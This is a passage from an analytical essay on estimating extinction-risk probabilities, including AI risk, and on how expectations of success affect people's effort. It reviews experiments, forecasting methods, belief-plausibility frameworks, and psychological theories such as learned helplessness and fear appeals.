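Maier and colleagues wanted to know how people choose when a disaster would end the game. Existing research gave conflicting predictions. People give extra weight to extreme events, which should make them cautious, but they also tend to look at one choice at a time and overlook what they could earn later, which should make them reckless.

An earlier experiment by Perfors and Van Dam found both patterns. They used a rare event that wiped out a player's winnings but let the game continue. When only the riskier of two lotteries carried this event, people avoided that lottery even if it was the better choice. When both carried it, people preferred the riskier lottery even if it was worse. This might mean people take more risks when they can't escape a disaster by being careful, but the players had to choose all their moves in advance and never saw the results.

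In the new task, 157 people each made 100 choices between a safe and a risky option. The safe option gave an even chance of 1p or nothing. The risky option had a 47.5% chance of 10p, a 47.5% chance of nothing and a 5% chance of "extinction". After extinction, the player could earn nothing more, and a mushroom cloud replaced the piggy bank on the screen. The 90 players in the Keep condition kept their earlier winnings if this happened, while the 67 in the Lose condition lost them all. Players knew all these probabilities and had 20 practice rounds.

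Under the Keep rule, the best plan is to play safe first and take risks later. A risky choice earns 4.75p on average and a safe one 0.5p, so taking the risk gains the player 4.25p but carries a 5% chance of losing the rest of the game. That is worth doing only if the rest of the game is worth less than 85p, because 5% of 85p is 4.25p. This becomes true after trial 56, so the player should take the risk in each of the last 44 trials. Players who did this would earn £1.13 on average, compared with 50p for always playing safe, although only 10% of them would survive to the end.

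Under the Lose rule, a player who took 44 risks would earn only 26p on average. Someone who had to fix the number of risks in advance should take eight or nine, for an average of 57p. Taking risks early and then adjusting is even better, because a player who wins early can protect the winnings, while one who doesn't has less to lose by carrying on. Maier and colleagues say they hadn't expected this before they worked out the solution on a computer.

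| | Keep | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors if everyone played the best strategy | 10% | 67% |
| Actual survivors | 23% | 57% |
| Estimated share of risky choices at trial 50 | 47% | 10% |

The players clearly understood the difference between the rules. In the Lose condition they came close to the best strategy, and the gap between 57% and 67% could be due to chance. Maier and colleagues describe the Keep players as risk-averse because more of them survived than the best strategy would predict. But at trial 50, when the best strategy is still to play safe, almost half of their choices were risky. They seem to have taken too few risks overall but too many early, when they had the most to lose. If humanity has a long future ahead, it is like a player near the start of the game, so taking too many risks early is the more worrying mistake.

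The task is very different from real decisions about extinction. The players knew the exact risk, could practise, and stood to lose about the price of a chocolate bar. A risk of 5% per choice is also far larger than most of the numbers forecasters argue about, so the results don't show whether people can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

### Estimating very small probabilities

According to Morris, some advocates of caution argue that if forecasters can't reliably distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, we should treat a forecast of 0.000001% for a catastrophe as if it were 0.001%. Stan Pinsent replies in a comment that people probably overstate such small probabilities more often than they understate them. They rarely think about events as unlikely as 0.000001%, so he expects some to say 0.001% when they mean something much smaller. If he is right, many low estimates are already too high,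 but nobody has tested this on extinction forecasts.

Researchers can test how well people estimate small risks by using risks that have known answers. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she reasoned that allergic reactions to stings were probably more common than deadly lightning strikes. She revised her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000.

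The comparison raised Rodriguez's estimate, whereas the graduates' estimates fell when they saw examples, so showing people known risks doesn't always lower their answers. It helped because she knew enough about stings and lightning to rank them. A forecaster has much less relevant knowledge when asked whether extinction from AI is more likely than death by lightning. Karger suggests working up to such questions gradually, for example by asking about the chance of dying from lightning in fifty years' time, when the present rate will be relevant but out of date.

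His colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment on how to ask about small and medium probabilities. After a few hundred people had taken part, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger warned that this might not last. Morris describes two further tests. Researchers can check whether a forecaster's answers contradict each other, and they can use simulated worlds in which they know the true probabilities. These tests could identify people who handle small probabilities well, but couldn't show that the same people know anything about engineered viruses or AI.

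### Pooling answers that include zero

Even if each forecaster uses numbers well, their answers still have to be combined. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) includes weighted averages of log-odds among the methods that have worked in tournaments. The unweighted version gives the geometric mean of the odds, which is the nth root of the product of n forecasters' odds. This works for ordinary questions, but a single answer of zero makes the combined odds zero, even if every other forecaster gives a high probability.

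Suppose five forecasters put the chance of extinction at 0, 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000, 1% and 20%. The table shows three ways of pooling their answers and four ways of treating the zero.

| Treatment of the zero | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds (as a probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 4.2% | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Replace it with 1 in a billion | 4.2% | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 21,000 |
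| Replace it with 1 in 10¹⁵ | 4.2% | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 330,000 |
| Leave it out | 5.3% | about 0.5% | about 1 in 1,400 |

Replacing the zero with 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10¹⁵ makes the geometric mean 16 times higher, although hardly anyone could say which number is closer to what the first forecaster meant. The same would happen with the 2018 survey, where a fifth of the answers for the next 100 years were also zero. Leaving the zeros out isn't neutral either, because it removes the least worried people. In this example, it multiplies even the median by about 50.

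The right way to average forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of them is right and you have no idea which, the mean is the right choice, because there is a one in five chance that the risk is 20%. If they all have roughly the same evidence and differ because each is careless with small numbers, the geometric mean makes more sense, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel. With extinction forecasts, both explanations are probably partly true, so it is best to publish the individual answers and more than one average. It also helps to ask anyone who says zero whether they would accept 1 in a million, or 1 in a billion, instead.

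### A procedure for making an estimate

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by following these steps. Researchers haven't shown that the whole procedure makes extinction forecasts more accurate, but it makes the reasons for an estimate easier to check. The example uses invented figures for extinction from nuclear war.

1. Define the event, with a date and a threshold. To meet the tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors by 2100, a nuclear war would have to kill 99.99994% of 8 billion people. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Morris's post, suspects that many forecasters really have in mind losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million survivors. The forecaster should also say what she assumes people will do about the risk. Morris recommends asking how likely the event is under one policy or another, which also shows whether she thinks action would help.

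2. Pick a reference class, a set of similar cases with a known record. Nuclear war has not occurred since 1945, which is some guide to the chance of a war. Past wars and plagues are a weaker guide to whether anyone would survive one, because none of them involved thousands of nuclear weapons. She settles on a 30% chance of a nuclear war by 2100.

3. Choose the order of magnitude in odds before choosing a number. Pinsent suggests asking whether the answer lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then narrowing it down. She puts the chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and chooses 1 in 3,000. Multiplying by 30% gives 1 in 10,000 overall. She should then write this as 0.01% and see whether she still believes it.

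4. Compare the answer with known risks, and with her other estimates. At 1 in 10,000, extinction from nuclear war is 30 times as likely as one person's death from lightning and five times as likely as a death from a sting. If that seems absurd, she should work out whether the estimate or her intuition is at fault. Pinsent also proposes checking the parts against the whole. Someone who gives 1% to extinction from all diseases and 0.8% to natural ones is saying that natural diseases account for 80% of the danger, which she may not believe.

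5. Allow for argument failure. She thinks there is a 5% chance that her reasoning about survivors is badly wrong, and in that case would put the risk at 1 in 200. Adding the two cases together, as in the formula for safety reports, gives about 1 in 2,900.

6. Give a range by changing the inputs. If she started from 1 in 100,000, with a 1% chance of a serious mistake and a risk of 1 in 1,000 if there was one, the total would be about 1 in 50,000. If she kept 1 in 10,000 but made those last two figures 20% and 1 in 50, it would be about 1 in 245. She can report 1 in 2,900 as her best estimate and use these two figures as the range.

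7. State what would change the estimate, and by how much. She might name better measurements of the smoke from burning cities, or evidence about how many people could live on stored food. The sizes of the changes have to be consistent. If she sees a 5% chance that new research will raise her estimate tenfold, she should be ready to cut it to about half if the research comes out the other way.

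## Objections to a single probability, and the alternatives

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that someone could follow every step of that procedure and still get a number that governments shouldn't use. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that people can give probabilities to one-off events, and they don't mind companies or researchers doing so. But a government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, has to be able to justify the restriction to them, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't do that.

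### The case against using the estimates

A forecaster might justify a probability by citing past cases. Insurers do this for drivers, and choosing a different set of past accidents might change their estimate by about 20%. For extinction from AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That is too strong, since the fate of species that met humans is some evidence of what a more capable newcomer can do, but nobody could get a percentage from it.

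Even plentiful data may not produce a reliable estimate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes a trend fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3 in a billion chance over 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths and the extension covers another seven, so a very slight downward curve in the line could make the answer 1,000 times lower.

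A tested theory can fill such a gap. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, people have estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether anyone could control the resulting AI.

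The remaining evidence is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except when it is below 1%, in which case they report 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from zero to one, reliably telling who is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

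A better test would need far fewer questions. If both forecasters answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under the log score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. A large tournament could ask that many. But skill at answering such questions might not carry over to extinction. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, you wouldn't believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year, even if they had an excellent record on elections.

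### Whether a decision needs a number

A government that does nothing about a risk has also made a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of an accident that would cost $1 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the accident is above 0.2%, because halving a 0.2% chance of losing $1 trillion saves $1 billion on average. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance is below 0.2%, even if nobody has written a number down, and an unstated number is harder for others to challenge. Beard and colleagues similarly argue that when a technology reduces one risk but increases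 another, nobody can weigh the two risks without quantifying them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that work on catastrophic AI risk mostly handles uncertainty through narrative and scenarios, which makes the work hard to use for setting risk thresholds.

This is a good reason to discuss numbers, but it doesn't make them reliable. The government's choice shows only whether its implied estimate is above or below 0.2%, and it may have rejected the rule for reasons other than cost. The calculation also needs an estimate of how much the rule would reduce the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't provide. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay comments that there isn't even a clear baseline for AI without safety work, because companies make their systems controllable to sell them.

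Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk, and reject them. Another reader replies that the risk could also be high, so governments should check that their policies would help in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable default for most laws, but it is a value judgement that doesn't follow from the forecasts being unreliable. Their prediction that restrictions would increase the risk also lacks a track record or a tested theory to support it.

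### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking experts for more than a probability. Lohn separates uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to ignorance, and thinks that for AI, ignorance is the main problem.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three could be anything. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. But you can be sure of only one star in six faces, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief, a technical term that means something different from credence. Up to four faces could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.

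He writes an expert's view of a catastrophe as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, Probability = C / (C + N)

Very different triplets can give the same probability:

| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
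| [0.1, 0.3, 0.6] | 10% | 70% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The top and bottom rows are Lohn's. The middle row uses an example from Beard and colleagues, in which some evidence gives 30% support to humanity surviving the next thousand years and 10% to its not surviving.

An expert with the top triplet thinks the chance of catastrophe is known, like the 1 in 4 chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses. There is nothing left to learn, so a decision-maker should spend money on reducing the risk rather than studying it. Lohn describes such a catastrophe as "mostly implausible", which is an odd description of a 1 in 4 chance. An expert with the bottom triplet has almost no evidence either way, so research could move the 25% almost anywhere. Swapping the 0.001 and the 0.003 would change the probability to 75%, and splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes,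 instead of leaving it out, would change it to 50%.

Lohn's questions could help people find out why they disagree. In the eight-week project described earlier, the sceptics estimated 0.1% and the concerned group 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the concerned group. They would then disagree only about the evidence that AI is safe. But nobody asked the groups Lohn's questions, and their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for danger.

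Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose two independent experts have Beliefs of 15% and 20% in a catastrophe. If the rest of each triplet is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty of no catastrophe, a standard method called Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, lower than either expert's figure. Here the rule works like Bayes' theorem with a prior of 50%, so it treats both figures as evidence of safety because they are below 50%. If both experts had started from a prior of 1%, their figures would be evidence of danger, and Bayes' theorem would combine them into 81%. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results, and calls this an important shortcoming.

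He also gives no rule for acting on a wide gap between Belief and Plausibility, though he suggests that high Plausibility might lead to more aggressive policy. With the bottom triplet, a government that acted on Belief would pay at most $0.5 billion for the safety rule that halves the chance of a $1 trillion accident, while one that acted on Plausibility would pay almost $500 billion. Plausibility is high for anything that nobody has investigated, including the possibility that the rule itself will cause a disaster, so a government that acted on it would have to fund precautions against every unexamined fear. If it acted on Belief instead, it would ignore new hazards until evidence arrived, which could be too late. A compromise between the two would again be a single number. The gap is more useful as a reason to do research, and to take cheap and reversible precautions in the meantime.

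### Ranges of probabilities

Another option is to give a range, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes an evaluator who puts the chance that a model will produce inaccurate information between 25% and 50%. She thinks this is at least as likely as getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, and at most as likely as getting heads in one toss.

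A range of probabilities can reflect our ignorance accurately but still leave a decision unsettled. If the chance of the $1 trillion accident is between 0.1% and 1%, the safety rule is too expensive at the low end and good value at the high end. A cautious government could choose the option with the best worst case, and would adopt the rule. It would do the same if the range ran from 1 in a trillion to 1%, so the lower end makes no difference. A more permissive approach allows any option that is best for some probability in the range, so the government may adopt the rule or reject it.

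A very wide range is also hard to narrow. Suppose someone expresses total ignorance about an asteroid strike by giving it every probability between zero and one, and then sees the astronomer's measurements, which multiply the odds by 500. The odds still run from almost zero to almost infinity, so this person learns no more from the measurements than someone who started at zero.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, derive a range for the chance that AI destroys humanity from four things that could prevent it. Technical progress might stall, people might ban dangerous research, powerful systems might have goals that let us survive, or people might reliably detect and disable systems that lack such goals. If each has a 5% to 25% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is between 32% and 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as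 24%, apparently an arithmetic mistake.) Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying ranges like this overstates the uncertainty, because the four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that any list of ways to survive will leave some out, so an estimate of the risk based on it will tend to be too high. An estimate like Carlsmith's, based on a list of ways to be destroyed, will tend to be too low for the same reason. Dung suggests using both methods and reporting the range between them. If the lower limit comes out above the upper one, at least one estimate is wrong. This check works only if both lists are about the same event. Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead, while Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070.

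Estimates from public debate are even harder to combine. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects three from AI researchers: more than 10% within a decade, about 50% with no date, and 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates cover different periods and conditions, so they don't form a single range of 10% to 70%.

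### Saying how easily the estimate would move

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey that asks AI models for a best estimate and for bounds such that the model is "90% confident the probability lies between them". If the probability is a credence, it is unclear what the model is 90% confident about. One sensible reading is that the bounds show where the estimate would probably end up after much more evidence.

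On this view, a forecaster should give one number and say how resilient it is, meaning how far new evidence is likely to move it. You might put the chance of a star at 1/3 both for Lohn's die and for a die whose six faces you have seen, two of them with stars. If you then see a fourth face of Lohn's die, the same method gives 1/2 if it has a star and 1/4 if it is blank. The chance for the other die stays at 1/3.

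Resilience matters when you can wait before deciding, but it makes no difference to a single bet you have to take now. Suppose two officials both put a risk at 1%, and an expensive precaution is worthwhile only above 1.5%. One thinks no study would change her estimate, so she has no reason to pay for one. The other expects a year of research to move his estimate to either 1.9% or 0.1%, with equal probability. The research could change his decision, so it may be worth paying for.

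The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does something similar in words. Beard and colleagues praise its reports for using separate terms for likelihood and for the authors' confidence, which is based on the evidence and how far experts agree. Words like "medium confidence" don't show how far an estimate might move, so numbers are better where people can give them. The sceptics gave such numbers when they said which discovery about AI would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

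For most decisions, this seems better than Lohn's triplets or a bare range, because it gives people a number to act on and shows how much the forecaster doesn't know. It is also partly testable. Forecasters may be bad at predicting how their own estimates will change, but researchers can check those predictions in five years.

### Does uncertainty support a modest figure?

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks uncertainty is a reason to take extinction seriously. He doesn't know which way of estimating the risk to trust, so he spreads his credence across different models. Humanity's long survival suggests that the risk is low, while the worries of many AI experts and the disappearance of other human species suggest that it could be high. Anything from about 0.1% to 5% for an existential catastrophe this century seems reasonable to him, and he leans towards 1%, though he admits that the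 numbers are basically made up.

A small credence in a high-risk model can account for most of the overall risk. If you give 98% of your credence to a model that puts the risk at 1 in a million and 2% to one that puts it at 50%, the overall risk is about 1%. To bring the overall risk below 0.1%, you would have to give the high-risk model less than 0.2%. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a later version of the argument, Chappell asks whether philosophers who dismiss AI risk are confident that it is negligible or think we should ignore it even if it isn't, and he finds both positions unreasonable.

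titotal describes how this kind of humility can go wrong. A man called Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes, has to give the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks 99% confidence that it won't would be arrogant, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower. Chappell could reply that Ed has no serious model in which an eruption is likely, whereas some well-informed people do have such models for AI, with reasons that others can examine. That answers the example, but it doesn't show whether a gloomy model deserves 2% of your credence or 0.2%.

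One old way to choose such weights is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when you have no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If the two possibilities are that superintelligent AI will arrive within ten years and that it won't, each gets 50%. If you divide the next thousand years into decades and assume it will arrive in one of them, each decade gets 1%. A commenter on *the basic argument for ai safety*, a forum post that makes Chappell's case, reasons in the second way and starts from a very low probability for any one decade.

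Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, applies indifference to the four ways of surviving AI:

| How you divide the possibilities | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| Four ways to survive, each with a 50% chance | 6.25% |
| Split oversight into methods that rely on well-behaved AI and methods that don't | 9.4% |
| Also separate out methods that rely on a research ban | 10.4% |
| Go back to the original four and add "something else" at 50% | 3.1% |
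| Treat "something else" as four separate ways to survive | 0.39% |

The highest estimate is 27 times the lowest. Some of the changes have a good reason, such as Grossi halving the chance that oversight succeeds because methods that rely on well-behaved AI can't work once the AI has turned out to be dangerous. But the drop from 3.1% to 0.39% comes from counting unknown possibilities as four instead of one. Dung adds that nobody can estimate the probability of "something else" without some idea of what it includes. Grossi concludes that we probably can't give the chance of destruction a number, or even a range, without assuming something about the possibilities we have missed.

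Chappell doesn't need equal weights, so a weaker form of his argument still holds. It is hard to justify near-certainty that every gloomy model is wrong, which is a good reason to adopt precautions that would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.1%. But the argument doesn't show whether to adopt one that is worthwhile only above 3%.

### Comparing the methods

Beard and colleagues reviewed more than 60 published estimates of existential hazards and rated ten ways of making them:

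| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
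| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys weighted by track record or reputation | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Training and structured discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Fault trees break a failure into the events that could cause it, and Bayesian networks also allow for links between those events. Large scientific models get the best ratings in the review, though the ratings are the reviewers' informal judgements. Researchers have such models for climate, pandemics and asteroids, but not for AI. Every estimate of AI risk in the review relied at least partly on someone's opinion.

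Estimates can also disagree when the method is clear. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the chance that research on dangerous flu viruses would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about subjective inputs therefore applies to some biological risks as well as to AI.

For AI, Beard and colleagues recommended structured discussion such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The 2022 tournament used a similar process, and few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor call the tournament a good example of transparency because it published participants' reasons, although they wouldn't base policy on its estimates. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that report only the combined numbers.

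## Theories of how expected success affects effort

The value of effort against a risk is the stakes multiplied by how much the effort changes the probability. If a doctor's treatment lowers her patients' chance of dying from 98% to 90%, she saves eight in every hundred she treats. A doctor who lowers the chance from 10% to 2% also saves eight. A high risk is therefore a reason to stop trying only if it is also a sign that effort changes little.

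### When the level of risk matters

One common assumption is that a given amount of effort adds the same amount to the log-odds of success wherever they start. Suppose a large research programme would add one unit on the natural scale, which multiplies the odds of survival by about 2.7:

| Chance of survival without the programme | With the programme | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
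| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

The programme does about 14 times as much good when the chance of survival is 50% as when it is 1%, and it does even less good at 99% than at 1%. On this assumption, near-certainty of survival is as good a reason to work on something else as near-certainty of extinction. But with 8 billion people alive, even raising the chance from 1% to 2.7% would save more than 130 million lives in expectation, so hardly any other project would be a better use of the effort.

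*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) recommends the log-odds scale when a small difference between two probabilities matters more than subtraction suggests, and Yudkowsky has proposed measuring progress towards survival in log-odds. Subtraction is the right measure for deciding where effort does the most good, because the expected number of lives saved depends on the change in the probability itself.

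For small amounts of effort, the gain is α × p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success and α is how far a unit of effort moves the log-odds. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) uses this formula to examine how uncertainty about p affects the gain. For example, a campaigner might give a bill a 50% chance of passing the city council. If the members are undecided, p is about 50% and p(1 − p) is about 0.25. But if the members will follow the mayor, who has already decided, and the campaigner doesn't know which way, the true chance might be either 1% or 99%. In both cases p(1 − p) is about 0.01, so lobbying the members does about 1/25 as much good, although the campaigner would still put the chance at 50%.

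For a given average p, effort generally achieves less on average when the true value is more uncertain. Forethought estimates that this uncertainty reduces the value of work on making the future very good, assuming humanity survives, by about 60%. The reduction is smaller for work on survival itself, partly because close calls with nuclear weapons make it hard to believe that survival was guaranteed. Both results depend on guesses about how likely different values of p are.

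Uncertainty can also make effort more valuable, if it raises the average. In the earlier example, a person was 90% sure of an argument that humanity is almost certain to die out. On the log-odds assumption, their effort is worth about 17 times as much as it would be if they were completely sure of the argument.

The weak point is α, the effect of effort on the odds, which Forethought acknowledges varies enormously between problems. A mission to deflect an asteroid might raise the chance of survival from 1% to 90%, while nobody can influence a fair coin toss, where the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who hears only that the odds are bad learns little about whether to help. "It is too late" is a claim about α as well as the chance of success, p, and most of the psychological theories treat the two differently.

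### Expectancy and value

Psychologists mostly study how people respond to their chances of success, which may differ from how they should respond. According to expectancy-value theory, people's choice of tasks, persistence and performance depend on how well they expect to do and how much they value the task. *International Students’ Motivation to Study Abroad*, which applies the theory, lists enjoyment, personal importance, usefulness and cost as the parts of value. Cost includes the effort a task takes, the alternatives a person gives up for it, and emotions such as stress and worry.

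At its simplest, the theory predicts that a hopeful message increases effort and a fatalistic one reduces it. A grim message may also discourage effort by making the work more distressing. But effort also depends on how much a person values the outcome, so someone who cares enormously about human survival might keep working even when the odds are low.

The psychologist John Atkinson's early version predicts instead that motivation falls as success becomes nearly certain. He assumed that people value a success more when it is less likely, which makes the motivation to succeed proportional to p(1 − p), with its peak at even odds. The log-odds model contains the same expression for a different reason. Atkinson had tests of skill in mind, in which an easy win brings little pride, but human survival is worth just as much if it turns out to be easy.

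"Expecting success" can also mean either believing that you can do a task or believing that doing it will bring the result you want, a distinction that *The Educational Situation Quality Model* takes from the psychologist Albert Bandura. For an exam, the two beliefs are nearly the same. But a volunteer for a disarmament campaign may be sure that she can write a good letter to a minister and doubt that it will help prevent a war. Telling her that humanity will probably survive may not change either belief.

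### Learned helplessness

In the 1960s, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave two groups of dogs identical electric shocks. Dogs in one group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the other group had a partner in the first, and its shocks ended only when the partner pressed the panel. The researchers then put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks learned to do this, as did dogs that had not been shocked before, but the dogs that had had no control failed to learn.

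Seligman and Maier explained this by comparing the probability of an outcome if the animal acts with its probability if the animal doesn't. The doctor's figures of 90% and 98% are two such probabilities. If the two are equal for every action, the animal has no control over the outcome. Seligman and Maier argued that the dogs had learned they had no control and expected this to remain true, so learned helplessness, in its original form, is a theory of how an animal becomes a fatalist.

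In *From helplessness to controllability* (2023), Baratta, Seligman and Maier largely reverse the explanation. They now think that prolonged shocks produce passivity by themselves, through a group of cells in the brainstem, and that animals learn control rather than the lack of it. When an animal detects that its actions work, circuits in the front of the brain suppress the passive response. This helps to explain why dogs that first received shocks they could stop did not become helpless after later shocks they couldn't stop. Most of the evidence on the brain comes from male rats.

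Under the original theory of learned helplessness, campaigners who learn that nothing works should do less, perhaps on unrelated problems too. Under the newer version, being told that they lack control may matter less than whether they have ever had any, so a group that wins a small local campaign first might cope better with later defeats. The dogs learned from dozens of shocks, and their passivity usually wore off within two or three days. Both versions describe learning from experience, so they fit an activist who has lost one campaign after another better than someone who has read a gloomy article.

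Hortal and Kwong suggest different remedies for people who have stopped believing that success is possible and people who still believe it is but feel bad about their chances. The first group needs evidence that success is attainable, such as stories of others who succeeded. Signs of gradual progress may be more useful to the second group. The same hopeful message might therefore help one reader but not another.

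### Fear with and without a way out

Health researchers have their own theories of how people respond to frightening messages. In the psychologist Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, people change their behavior most when they think a threat is serious and believe they can do something about it. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model also explains what happens when people see the threat but no way to deal with it.

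*Effects of immediate and distant health consequences*, a study of health warnings on sweets, describes how people in Witte's model first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and ask whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, people who answer yes try to control the danger by acting on the advice, while those who answer no try to control their fear by rejecting the message.

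A fatalistic message is therefore the worst kind in this model, because it combines a large threat with no effective response. A reassuring message also fails, because it makes the threat seem too small to bother with. A message should work if it presents the threat as serious and tells people something they can do that helps.

Witte's model and learned helplessness both predict less effort after a fatalistic message, but for different reasons. A helpless person still believes in the danger. In Witte's model, people may control their fear by deciding that the danger was exaggerated, which should lower their estimate of the risk. Researchers could check this by asking people to estimate the risk before and after the message.

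The model fits extinction less well than health. Someone who fears lung cancer can lower their own risk by quitting smoking, but no individual action gives much protection from a nuclear war. People would have to believe that a group can succeed and that their part in it matters, which is harder to convince them of in a short message.

### Complacency and pleasant fantasies

Hope could also reduce effort, most simply through complacency, when people ease off because they think they will succeed anyway. Easing off is sometimes reasonable, since extra effort adds little when the chance of success is already 99%. It becomes a mistake when people are overconfident, or when the stakes are so high that the last percentage point still matters a great deal.

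*The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future* (Oettingen and Mayer, 2002) reports a study in which 83 male students in Germany were asked how likely they were to find a suitable job. Two years later, 40 of them answered follow-up questions. Those who had expected success had more job offers and higher salaries, but hadn't sent out more applications. Among students with a crush on someone, those who thought a relationship likely were more likely to start one, but not clearly more likely to have declared their feelings. People with high expectations reported working harder only in a study of an exam, and the correlation was weak, at 0.20.

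Oettingen and Mayer suggest that the confident job seekers felt little need to send many applications. They may be right, but the confident students sent about as many applications as the others, and complacency would have led them to send fewer. Students with good records also have good reason to expect offers, so their expectations may have predicted success without causing it.

The results for fantasies were more surprising. An expectation is a judgement of how likely something is, while a positive fantasy is a pleasant image of it happening, and a person can have either without the other. Students who often had positive fantasies about starting work, relative to how often they had negative ones, sent out fewer applications, got fewer offers and earned less. Oettingen and Mayer suggest that people enjoy the success in their heads and overlook what they would have to do to achieve it.

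In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (2011), Kappes and Oettingen tested whether fantasies cause the loss of effort. They asked 164 women to imagine wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined how much everyone admired them, and half questioned whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which rises when people prepare for effort, fell by 1.7 points on average in the first group and rose by 0.2 in the second. The difference was small compared with the average reading of 109 and only just reached statistical significance. In a second experiment, students who had positive fantasies about winning a $200 essay prize reported less energy than students who had negative ones. Feeling less energetic for a few minutes does not show that people would give up on a problem that lasts decades.

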